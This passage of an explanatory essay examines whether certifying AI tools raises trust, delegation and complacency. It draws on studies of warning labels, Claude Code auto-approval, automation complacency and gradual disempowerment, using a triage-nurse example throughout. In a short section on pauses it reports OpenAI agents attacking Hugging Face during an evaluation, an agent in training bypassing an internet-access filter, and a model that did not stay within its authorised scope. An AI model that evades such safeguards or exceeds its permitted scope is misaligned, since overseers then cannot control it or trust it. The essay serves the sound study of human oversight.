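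The stakes were also small. Someone who was right 55% of the time lost an average of 10.5 coins, worth a few pence, by answering alone. People might accept that loss just to answer the question themselves, but a nurse with a full waiting room has less reason to make a decision for its own sake.

### If a label lowers trust, do people rely on AI less?

Warning labels can test the link between trust and behaviour by trying to lower trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk with a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, meaning to always treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

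Some participants saw no label above the chat, and others saw one of three labels. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18. But they didn't significantly change how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

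Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see an AI and how much it influences them. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that trust does affect influence but the labels lowered trust too little for the effect to be detected. If trust affected influence as strongly as it correlated with money in the investment experiment, a fall of 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations in trust would reduce influence by only 0.05 to 0.08. The two stronger labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. Even this large study could not distinguish effects of that size from zero.

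The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 was the smallest that would matter. For belief in being right, the confidence intervals for the two stronger labels include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the study leaves open whether these labels have a useful effect.

Accepting a chatbot's flattering view of an argument also differs from letting it make a decision. People may find it easier to ignore a warning when the advice is pleasant, but a nurse has no such motive to agree with a triage tool. The experiment is better evidence that a short label has little effect than that trust doesn't matter.

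### What if a certified system is wrong?

If the claim is right, the danger is that people will accept a certified system's mistakes. In the investment experiment, Tausch and colleagues expected a loss to damage trust more in a certified or verified adviser than in one without assurance, because people would have expected more of the assured adviser. The fall in trust varied somewhat between the four advisers, but follow-up tests showed no significant difference between any two. The human adviser may have lost the most trust.

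Sound advice can still lead to a loss on the stock market, and participants learned about the loss only after they had invested. In the experiment on bacterial infestations described earlier, certified AI did perform badly, and people trusted it less as a result. But the fall in trust doesn't show how many of its wrong answers they had already accepted.

In a direct test, researchers would give nurses a triage tool that makes some mistakes and tell a random half of them that it is certified. They would measure trust before the first case and then count how often each group accepted the tool's suggestions. They would need to count both right and wrong suggestions, because a certificate could make nurses accept more of each.

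Suppose the tool is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the certificate raises the share of right suggestions that nurses accept by 5 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 10. Nurses would then accept 45 more right suggestions and 10 more wrong ones. The certificate would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong suggestion were more than four and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might well be the case in triage, where a wrong suggestion can leave a stroke patient in the waiting room.

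## Does delegation grow as people use a system?

The third step of the claim is that people hand over more decisions the longer they use a system. Most experiments on trust in AI last an hour or less, so they can't show what a nurse will do after two years with a triage tool. The largest body of evidence on longer use comes from programmers, whose AI agents are sold without official approval.

### How programmers' habits change

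Claude Code is a coding *agent*, an AI system that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval to let it work without asking. This moves it from level 5 to about level 7 on the scale of automation described earlier.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed records of how people used its agent, Claude Code. A *turn* in the table lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

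| Measure | Start of comparison | End of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

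The "longest turns" are at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed.

Auto-approval is a form of delegation, so experienced users delegate more than new ones. It is less clear whether they also oversee the agent less.

### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often than new users, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

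The less comforting reading is that a few interruptions have replaced many checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Suppose each turn contains ten actions. Over 100 turns, a programmer who approves every action by hand makes 1,000 decisions, while an experienced user with auto-approval might interrupt nine times. The experienced user may have watched the other 91 turns closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

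Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

A rough calculation shows what Anthropic's explanation would require. Suppose users interrupt *a* per cent of turns in auto-approved sessions and *m* per cent in the rest, and these rates don't change with experience. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, then

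0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5 for new users, and

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9 for experienced ones.

The solution is *a* = 21 and *m* = 1. The switch to auto-approval could explain the whole rise only if users interrupt auto-approved turns about 21 times as often as other turns. If the gap is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more within the same kind of session, because they are more watchful, more impatient or doing harder work. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would help settle whether the switch explains the whole rise.

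Saving effort probably explains part of the change. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was found in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, regardless of how much people trust the agent. Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

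Programming is also unusually easy to check afterward, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works and can usually undo a bad change. A nurse who lets a tool send a patient to the waiting room may not learn that it was wrong until the patient collapses. Anthropic accepts that the shift may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

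### Did the same people change?

The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, weekends included. Such heavy users may already have differed from other users when they signed up.

Of 100 hypothetical new users, 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40% (10 of 25), although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic could check for this by looking at the early sessions of people who later reached 750. If those users were already auto-approving 40% of the time, experience did not cause the difference.

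The default setting could also make delegation appear to grow. Some people would turn on auto-approval on their first day if they knew about it, but they do so only when they discover it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate choice by its developers rather than an inevitable result of its capability. If Claude Code turned on auto-approval by default, delegation might start high and fall as users had bad experiences. Randomly varying the default among new users would show how much of the growth the default causes.

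Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the records don't measure trust. Improvements in the models don't easily explain all of the rise, because the longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each new release if capability were the only cause. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may have happened because new kinds of users had arrived, or because people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

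Among Anthropic's own staff, improvements in the tool may explain more of the change. Their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over the same months that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean they became complacent.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells the agent, and it uses the results to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action. It lists most of the limitations described here, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

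Anthropic (2026) has since let three outside research groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. It had no right to block unwelcome findings. The groups saw only totals that Claude had compiled. A Stanford University team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This is a broader sense of "delegate" than the one used here, because someone who rewrites a draft has not given the AI authority to decide. The study also covers a single period, so it can't show whether delegation grew.

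### What happens over repeated tasks?

Experiments can follow the same people from one task to the next, though usually not for long. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) had 56 people at an Italian technical university answer questions about seven short videos. After each one, participants saw an answer that they believed came from an AI and rated their trust in it. They then chose whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video in the future, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

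With each successive task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22. From the first task to the seventh, that makes

1.22⁶ ≈ 3.3.

For someone who began with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation, the chance would rise to about 27%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the factor of 1.02 to 1.45.

Trust didn't rise in the same way over the session, so delegation can apparently increase while people's stated trust stays about the same. Trust was still linked to delegation from one task to the next. When participants trusted the AI one point more than they usually did, on a scale from 0 to 4, their odds of choosing stronger delegation were about 15 times as high. But delegation still grew over the session after the researchers controlled for trust, so growing trust does not explain the increase.

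Every participant in the analysis completed all seven tasks, so a changing mix of people can't explain the growth in delegation, although it could explain the growth seen in Claude Code. The researchers can't say what caused it. Participants may have learned the task, become more comfortable with AI or grown tired. Delegating more was also reasonable for some of them, since 27 of the 56 saw only correct answers.

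The choices were also hypothetical and had no effect on the next task. Most participants remained cautious anyway, choosing full delegation in only 12% of cases, compared with 59% for checking. Even when they gave the AI one of the two highest trust ratings, they kept control 79% of the time.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer use of a system that learned from its users. Ten participants used an agent on two consecutive days to organise a seminar series, with other AI systems playing the invited speakers. The agent proposed plans, drafted emails, and turned the participants' corrections into rules and templates for later use.

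On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75. They were already comfortable letting it draft emails and became more so. Their comfort with letting it send emails without review started much lower, at about 3, and rose to only about 4.3. One participant said they would intervene more at first, but after consistent good work, "I'm going to let it act on its own."

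People's comfort with letting the agent send emails unreviewed hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. These emails deal with situations the rules don't cover, so good work on routine invitations is weak evidence of how the agent will handle them. A nurse who delegates in the same way would let the triage tool handle sprained ankles but would herself assess patients whose symptoms make no sense to her.

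The increase may have been justified, because the agent was learning what each participant wanted. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts, who may have wanted to please them. When two organisers later used the agent for real events, the researchers had them approve every action, so it is unknown whether the organisers would eventually have stopped checking.

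### Do people's beliefs keep changing?

If experience drives delegation, people should revise their opinion of a system as they see how it performs. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants revised their beliefs by about half as much as they should have, on average. The same researchers later examined that average more closely in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that participants did not change their rating of the AI after 67% of the answers. When they did change it, they adjusted it on average by close to the right amount given the evidence.

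Some participants never changed their ratings during the 30 trials, which stayed about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. The others started about as far off but ended 21 points away. If a certificate leads some nurses to overrate a tool, months of use may therefore correct the opinions of some of them but not others.

But a participant's belief could change without their rating changing, since someone whose estimate rises from 80% to 82% may not bother to move the slider. Participants were about as likely to change their rating after delegating a question as after answering it themselves, so delegating did not stop them from noticing how the AI performed. However, the researchers told them the right answer every time, whereas an emergency department rarely finds out what happened to a patient it sent home.

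Studies over longer periods suggest that what people learn depends on more than a system's overall accuracy. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises several by Kahr and colleagues. When people made repeated legal decisions with AI advice, their trust depended on the advice's accuracy, the type of explanation and when errors occurred. In a field study, logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system even though they knew it was imperfect. Transparency and consistency mattered as well as performance.

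If the timing of errors matters, a nurse who sees a tool make a mistake in the first week of using it may never turn on automatic triage, while another who sees the same mistake after a year may disregard it.

### What do people want to keep for themselves?

Growth in delegation may also stop at certain tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each participant considered one task from each of nine areas of life.

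Overall, 16% of the answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount". The figures were 10% and 21% for travel, and 32% and 10% for mental health and emotional support. People therefore accept more automation for some tasks than for others, but even in the most sensitive area, about two-thirds of the answers were for at least some automation.

"None" describes only what participants would want now, and experience could change that. People who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after the researchers controlled for trust and other factors. This could be because use leads to more delegation, but the result is equally consistent with people trying AI first on the tasks they most want to get rid of.

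Many of those who accepted some automation wanted the AI to do most of a task but leave the final decision to them. One wanted an agent that finds appointment times to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." Only 9% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a similar form of control, although the question did not mention oversight. Programmers start with that kind of approval in Claude Code, but as they gain experience, a growing share of their sessions run without it. Survey answers may therefore be a poor guide to the settings people will use after several hundred sessions.

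### Growth at an AI company

The steepest reported rise is at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February.

Certification can't have caused this rise, because Anthropic doesn't need official approval to let its own model run experiments, and its researchers know far more about Claude than they could learn from a certificate. Better models and pressure to keep up with rivals are more likely causes. Trust may also have played a part, but it would have come from the researchers' experience with Claude.

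Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, which may not match a researcher's judgment of who is leading. Claude's share can also rise without people handing over any work. Suppose people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one. If people still lead 99 and Claude leads another 34 that nobody would otherwise have had time for, its share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134). If the index counts all work this way, part of the rise may be extra work rather than a handover.

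Anthropic's figures show that delegation can grow quickly without certification. They can't show whether it would have grown faster with a certificate.

### When people take decisions back

Delegation can also shrink. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

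A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

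Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a planned release puts a company at a disadvantage when it has strong competitors, so the decision is some evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns.

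These decisions mainly concerned what OpenAI did with its own models, so they don't show whether customers took decisions back from AI systems they were already using. Anthropic's records of auto-approval end before the incidents, but newer records could show whether programmers turned it off afterwards and how soon they turned it on again.

Delegation can grow in the long run despite setbacks. Suppose a hospital raises the share of cases its AI tool decides by 2 percentage points each month, but once a year cuts it by 10 points after an accident. The share still rises by 14 points a year. To find out whether delegation is growing, researchers need records that cover several incidents and the recoveries after them.

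### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control over society through many small handovers, without any AI system seizing power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work and thinking, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

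Voting and consumer choice might still exist but have less effect. The losses would reinforce each other, since whoever holds economic power can influence politics and culture, which affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could become effectively irreversible.

Competition can lead people to hand over decisions to AI even if nobody trusts it. For example, two hospitals might each decide whether to keep their triage nurses or automate. The table shows how well one hospital does, in arbitrary units.

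| Its own choice | The other hospital keeps its nurses | The other hospital automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nurses | 10 | 5 |
| Automate | 12 | 8 |

Each hospital does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and get 8. Both would have preferred to keep their nurses and get 10, but neither can bring that about alone.

Dependence then makes it harder to go back. If rebuilding a team of nurses costs 4 units and the figures are yearly, an agreement to return would pay for itself in two years. If the experienced nurses have retired and nobody is left to train new ones, it might take decades. A hospital that distrusted the tool would then keep using it because it had no alternative.

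De Jong describes a related pressure on the design of AI tools. Some tools make professionals stop and think before they accept advice. If a rival tool offers the same support without the delay, organisations face pressure to buy it instead. This is also an argument, not a measured result, and de Jong leaves open whether design or policy can resist the pressure.

One objection is that governments can change the payoffs. A law requiring both hospitals to keep their nurses would leave each with 10, and neither could undercut the other. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that states are under pressure too. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, and it may hesitate to slow down an industry that rival countries are promoting. But elections don't stop working because the source of taxes changes. The argument holds only if voters lose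 influence before they notice the problem and act on it.

People might also use AI to defend their interests. An assistant that really serves its user could warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. This would help people who don't know they are losing influence, but it would help less with the problem in the table. The hospital director's assistant could understand the whole situation and still correctly advise automating, because one hospital can't solve the problem alone. To solve it, the assistant would have to help hospitals reach and enforce an agreement.

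Past automation is another reason for doubt. Machines took over most farm work in rich countries, but ordinary people moved to other jobs the economy needed and kept their political power. Whether that happens again depends on how much work AI leaves that people do better or more cheaply. If it leaves enough, institutions will still need people and the argument's premise will be false. If AI can eventually do nearly everything, past technologies are a poor guide to its effects.

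OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that competition hasn't yet made handovers irreversible. But they are a weak test of dependence because the company still had the staff to take over, whereas a hospital without triage nurses couldn't pause its triage tool for two weeks.

This argument does not depend on trust in certificates, but certification could still affect how fast hospitals hand over decisions. If the law forbids automatic triage until a regulator has approved a tool, a demanding approval process delays every hospital equally. Once one tool is approved, the first hospital to use it gains an advantage and the others have to follow, whether or not their nurses trust it.

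## When do people stop checking a system that usually works?

The fourth step of the claim is that people check the system less over time. This step needs separate evidence, because people can hand over many decisions and still check them.

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people check automated systems, mostly in flight simulations, where they can choose when the automation fails and count how many people notice.

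### Missed failures in a flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When a gauge showed an abnormal value, the system usually corrected the problem, but participants were supposed to correct it themselves if the system didn't.

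The automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation with changing reliability.

When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. So people stop checking only when they have other work to do as well as a system with a good record. If nurses behave the same way, a nurse may catch a triage tool's mistakes on a quiet night but miss the same mistakes when the waiting room is full, even if the nurse's trust in the tool hasn't changed.

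Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not prevent it. Experience may even make complacency more likely. A nurse who has seen a tool get thousands of cases right has more reason to turn her attention to other work than a nurse on her first shift, and she probably has more colleagues interrupting her with questions.

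Dependence on automation leads flight crews to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly, according to *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a report by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), Challen, Denny and colleagues write that users of an imperfect decision aid are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

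### Did people look too rarely?

A person can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray pointed out that even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures, because she can't look everywhere at once. This is why he and Toshiyuki Inagaki insisted on the benchmark discussed earlier, the best possible rate of checking.

Bagheri and Jamieson estimated that rate in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They had repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 participants, using an infrared tracker to record where each one looked. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 87.5% of them at high reliability, leaving 2 for the participant, and 56.25% at low reliability, leaving 7. Participants had ten seconds to notice each remaining malfunction, and nobody told them if they missed one.

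In the model, *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of a person's looks that go to the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display. Each task has a cost between 0 (perfect performance) and 1 (complete failure), which falls as she looks at that display more often. For the gauges, the cost is the share of failures she misses. The best strategy makes the total as small as possible:

C₁(*x*) + C₂(*y*) + C₃(*z*), where *x* + *y* + *z* = 1.

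The researchers estimated these losses by having people look at one display at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome. In the best strategy, about 23% of looks go to the gauges, 65% to steering and 12% to fuel. At one look per second, that means checking the gauges every 4.3 seconds.

This result is almost the same for both levels of reliability. An abnormal gauge reading stays visible for ten seconds however rare such readings are, so catching a given share of failures takes as much looking when there are two as when there are seven. But the result also depends on the model's penalty for missed failures, which is the same for missing both of two as for missing all seven. If every missed failure carried the same penalty, people with the more reliable automation should look at the gauges less often, and part of what the model counts as a lapse would be sensible.

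People using a system with constantly high reliability looked at the gauges less than the other groups did and less than the model recommends. They also detected the fewest failures. Their monitoring became less efficient during the first half-hour session but then improved, and by the eighth of the twelve blocks it was comparable to that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement counts against complacency, which should grow with longer use.

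But these participants kept missing more failures than the others even after they looked more often. They may have been looking at the gauges without taking in what they saw. So even if a log shows that a nurse opened every case, a hospital can't be sure that she would have noticed a wrong category.

Neither experiment is evidence that people gradually stop checking over months. The decline in the 1993 study appeared within 20 minutes, and the decline in the replication partly reversed within two hours. A nurse who stops checking a system after two years may do so for other reasons, such as a growing workload or a new hospital policy.

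### Missing warnings and wrong instructions

In a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied errors that go uncaught. They gave students simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments. The students knew the instruments were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't.

When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students who had never had an aid (an error of *omission*). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many students followed it even though their instruments contradicted it (an error of *commission*).

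A nurse can catch a false sepsis warning by examining the patient, but to catch a missing one she has to examine the patients the tool has not flagged, who are usually the great majority. Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case as normal. A hospital that reviews only the cases its tool marks as urgent would therefore miss the cases where this bias is thought to be strongest.

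How much of the task the automation does also matters. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, found that when automation did more of the task, people performed better and had a lower workload as long as it worked, but coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting the action. If a tool only highlights worrying vital signs, the nurse still has to reach her own conclusion, but if it assigns a category, she can simply agree with it.

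Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that, when both tools work, nurses get 94% of cases right with the tool that highlights vital signs and 98% with the tool that assigns categories. When the tools fail, nurses get 80% right with the first and 40% with the second. If *f* is the share of cases in which a tool fails, assigning categories gives better results on average when

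4 × (1 − *f*) > 40 × *f*.

This is true if *f* is below about 9%. If both tools fail in one case in fifty, the hospital will make fewer mistakes with the tool that assigns categories, even though its nurses have become much worse at correcting the tool's failures.

### Fewer errors despite weaker checking

The same thing can happen when a tool improves. Suppose a triage tool gets 5% of categories wrong and the nurse catches 80% of these errors. The share of patients who end up in the wrong category is

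5% × (1 − 0.80) = 1.0%.

After an update, the tool gets only 1% wrong. The nurse rarely sees an error now, so she pays less attention and catches only 30% of them:

1% × (1 − 0.30) = 0.7%.

Patients are less likely to end up in the wrong category, although human oversight is much weaker. Even if the nurse stopped checking altogether, 1% of patients would end up in the wrong category, the same as before the update.

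A certificate can change the nurse's behaviour without any improvement in the tool. If it led her to catch 30% of errors instead of 80% while the tool still got 5% wrong, the share would rise to

5% × (1 − 0.30) = 3.5%.

So weaker checking is most dangerous when trust improves and the tool does not.

Even when the total falls, the errors that remain may be more severe. Suppose 10 of the tool's errors per 10,000 patients are severe, such as sending a stroke patient to the waiting room, and the update corrects only minor errors. The table uses the same error and detection rates as before.

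| Per 10,000 patients | Minor errors by the tool | Minor errors nobody catches | Severe errors by the tool | Severe errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 490 | 98 | 10 | 2 |
| After the update | 90 | 63 | 10 | 7 |

Uncaught errors fall from 100 to 70, but severe ones rise from 2 to 7. The change does more harm than good if a severe error is more than seven times as harmful as a minor one. A missed stroke is surely more than seven times as harmful as an unnecessary wait with a sprained ankle.

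The average is also misleading when errors come in clusters. AI systems can be bad at detecting that their input differs from their training data, so a usually reliable system may keep making confident mistakes. Challen and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing eye disease that worked well on scans from one machine but not on those from another. A hospital that replaced its scanner could get wrong results for many patients in a row.

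A watchful nurse might notice such a cluster early. If she catches 80% of errors, she has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of missing the first three. A less watchful nurse who catches 30% has about a 34% chance (0.7³). These figures assume that missing one error doesn't make a nurse more likely to miss the next. If the errors are all hard to spot for the same reason, even the watchful nurse could miss all three.

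Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, write that automation has made aviation safer overall but has also introduced a new class of failures. They add that the risk of rare events with several interacting causes is particularly hard to assess. A certifier who tests a tool on a few thousand ordinary cases may never see such an event.

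### When is a check worth the effort?

As the earlier example of review times showed, a nurse who checks a reliable tool less may be using her time well. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a check with its cost. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the tool's output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check.

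The nurse doesn't know *p*, so she acts on what she believes it to be, and this is where a certificate can affect her decision. Suppose a check costs $3 of her time and catches 80% of errors, and that each uncaught error does $500 worth of harm. Checking pays if *p* is above

3 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.75%.

If she thinks the tool is wrong 1% of the time, she checks. If a certificate lowers her estimate to 0.5%, she stops.

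Whether she is right to stop depends on the true error rate. If it is 0.5%, each skipped check saves $1 on average, because a check costs $3 and prevents an average of $2 in harm. If it is 1%, each skipped check loses $1 on average. If the tool is wrong for 5% of children, a group the certifier never examined, each skipped check on a child loses $17 on average.

For possible strokes, where an uncaught error might do $50,000 worth of harm, checking is worth the cost if the tool is wrong more than once in about 13,000 cases. Both of the nurse's estimates of the error rate are far higher than that, so the certificate should not change what she does. This suggests a test for complacency. Nurses who are told that a tool is certified are following the rule if they check sprained ankles less but possible strokes as much as before. If they check strokes less too, they are probably being complacent.

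*Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) modeled how people search for information and make decisions, and showed that changing strategy makes sense when the reliability of the information changes.

But a decision that is sensible for the nurse may be bad for her patients, because she makes the effort to check while a patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error. If she gives that harm only a tenth of its full weight, she will stop checking whenever she thinks the tool is wrong less than 7.5% of the time.

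The economist Mackowiak uses a model of people who can process only limited information to describe a related problem. They are unprepared for a situation when it is unlikely and the best response to it is unrelated to what works in normal times. They are also less prepared when preparing is more useful if others prepare too. Under some conditions in the model, society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events. A hospital where each nurse assumes that nobody else is ready for the triage tool to fail could be in this position, since one prepared nurse can't run the department by hand.

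The rule also leaves out what a nurse learns from checking. By checking, she can catch today's error and find out whether her estimate of *p* is still correct. If she stops checking entirely, she has no way to notice that an update has made the tool worse. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the rule wouldn't justify checking any particular case.

### Do people also trust good advice too little?

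People don't always depend on automation too much. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid for telling two kinds of signal apart. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, but in other recent studies, people with an aid had fallen well short of the best possible performance.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a naval task. Participants moved their own ship on a screen and watched how six others responded, to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them. In the team's earlier research, unaided people were right about half the time. An imperfect aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made participants faster and more accurate, but they still did worse than they could have.

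According to Patton and colleagues, people with an automated aid usually do better than they would alone but worse than a highly reliable aid would by itself. They also cite evidence that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures. If so, a certificate could raise a nurse's trust in a system without making her worse at catching the system's mistakes.

### What if people know how reliable a system is?

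In the replication with the eye tracker, participants knew only that the automation would sometimes fail. In a separate 2004 experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants how reliable the automation was and how its reliability depended on the circumstances, and these participants detected failures better.

This is the closest test of how a certificate might affect checking by changing how often people expect a system to fail. It suggests that telling people how reliable a system is need not make them careless. But the participants learned when the automation was likely to fail, and most certificates don't include that information. A nurse who knows only that a tool was certified has no reason to check its results more carefully for small children, even if the tool is weak with them.

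A general warning seems to help less. The students in the 1999 experiment knew their aid could be wrong, and many still followed it when the instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with the 2004 experiment if people need to know specifically where to look.

There is little direct evidence on how certificates affect checking. In the online study of bacterial infestations described earlier, participants were slightly less vigilant towards certified AI before they had used it. In the test proposed earlier, a random half of nurses learn that a triage tool is certified. Researchers could also tell a random half of each group the tool's true error rate. If the certificate reduced checking only among nurses who didn't know the error rate, they would be using it as a substitute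 for that information. If it also reduced checking among nurses who did know, they would be checking less for some other reason, perhaps because they thought the certifier would take the blame.

### Do safety measures make people careless?

Economists have debated a similar question about cars. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American regulations requiring seat belts and other safety equipment had not reduced road deaths as intended. He estimated that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. This is called *risk compensation*, or the Peltzman effect.

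Other researchers disputed his statistical methods, and later evidence was more encouraging. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater seat-belt use reduced deaths overall. They found no significant evidence that it led people to drive more dangerously.

Risk compensation can matter even when it cancels only part of the benefit. If the nurse had kept catching 80% of errors after the triage tool's update, the share of patients in the wrong category would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.2%. Because she relaxed, it fell only to 0.7%. Patients were still better off, but relaxing cancelled 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points of possible improvement, or more than 60%.

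The nurse may also have more reason to compensate than a driver. Skipping a check saves her two minutes right away and puts somebody else's health at risk, whereas a driver gains little from driving carelessly and may get hurt. Studies of drivers who use assistance systems are closer to her situation, because those drivers also have to supervise a machine.

The comparison with seat belts also fails because a seat belt protects even a careless driver, while a certificate protects people only if the examiner kept bad tools off the market or made their makers improve them. A nurse who relaxes because of a certificate issued after poor checks becomes less careful without getting a safer tool.

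### Evidence from doctors who use AI

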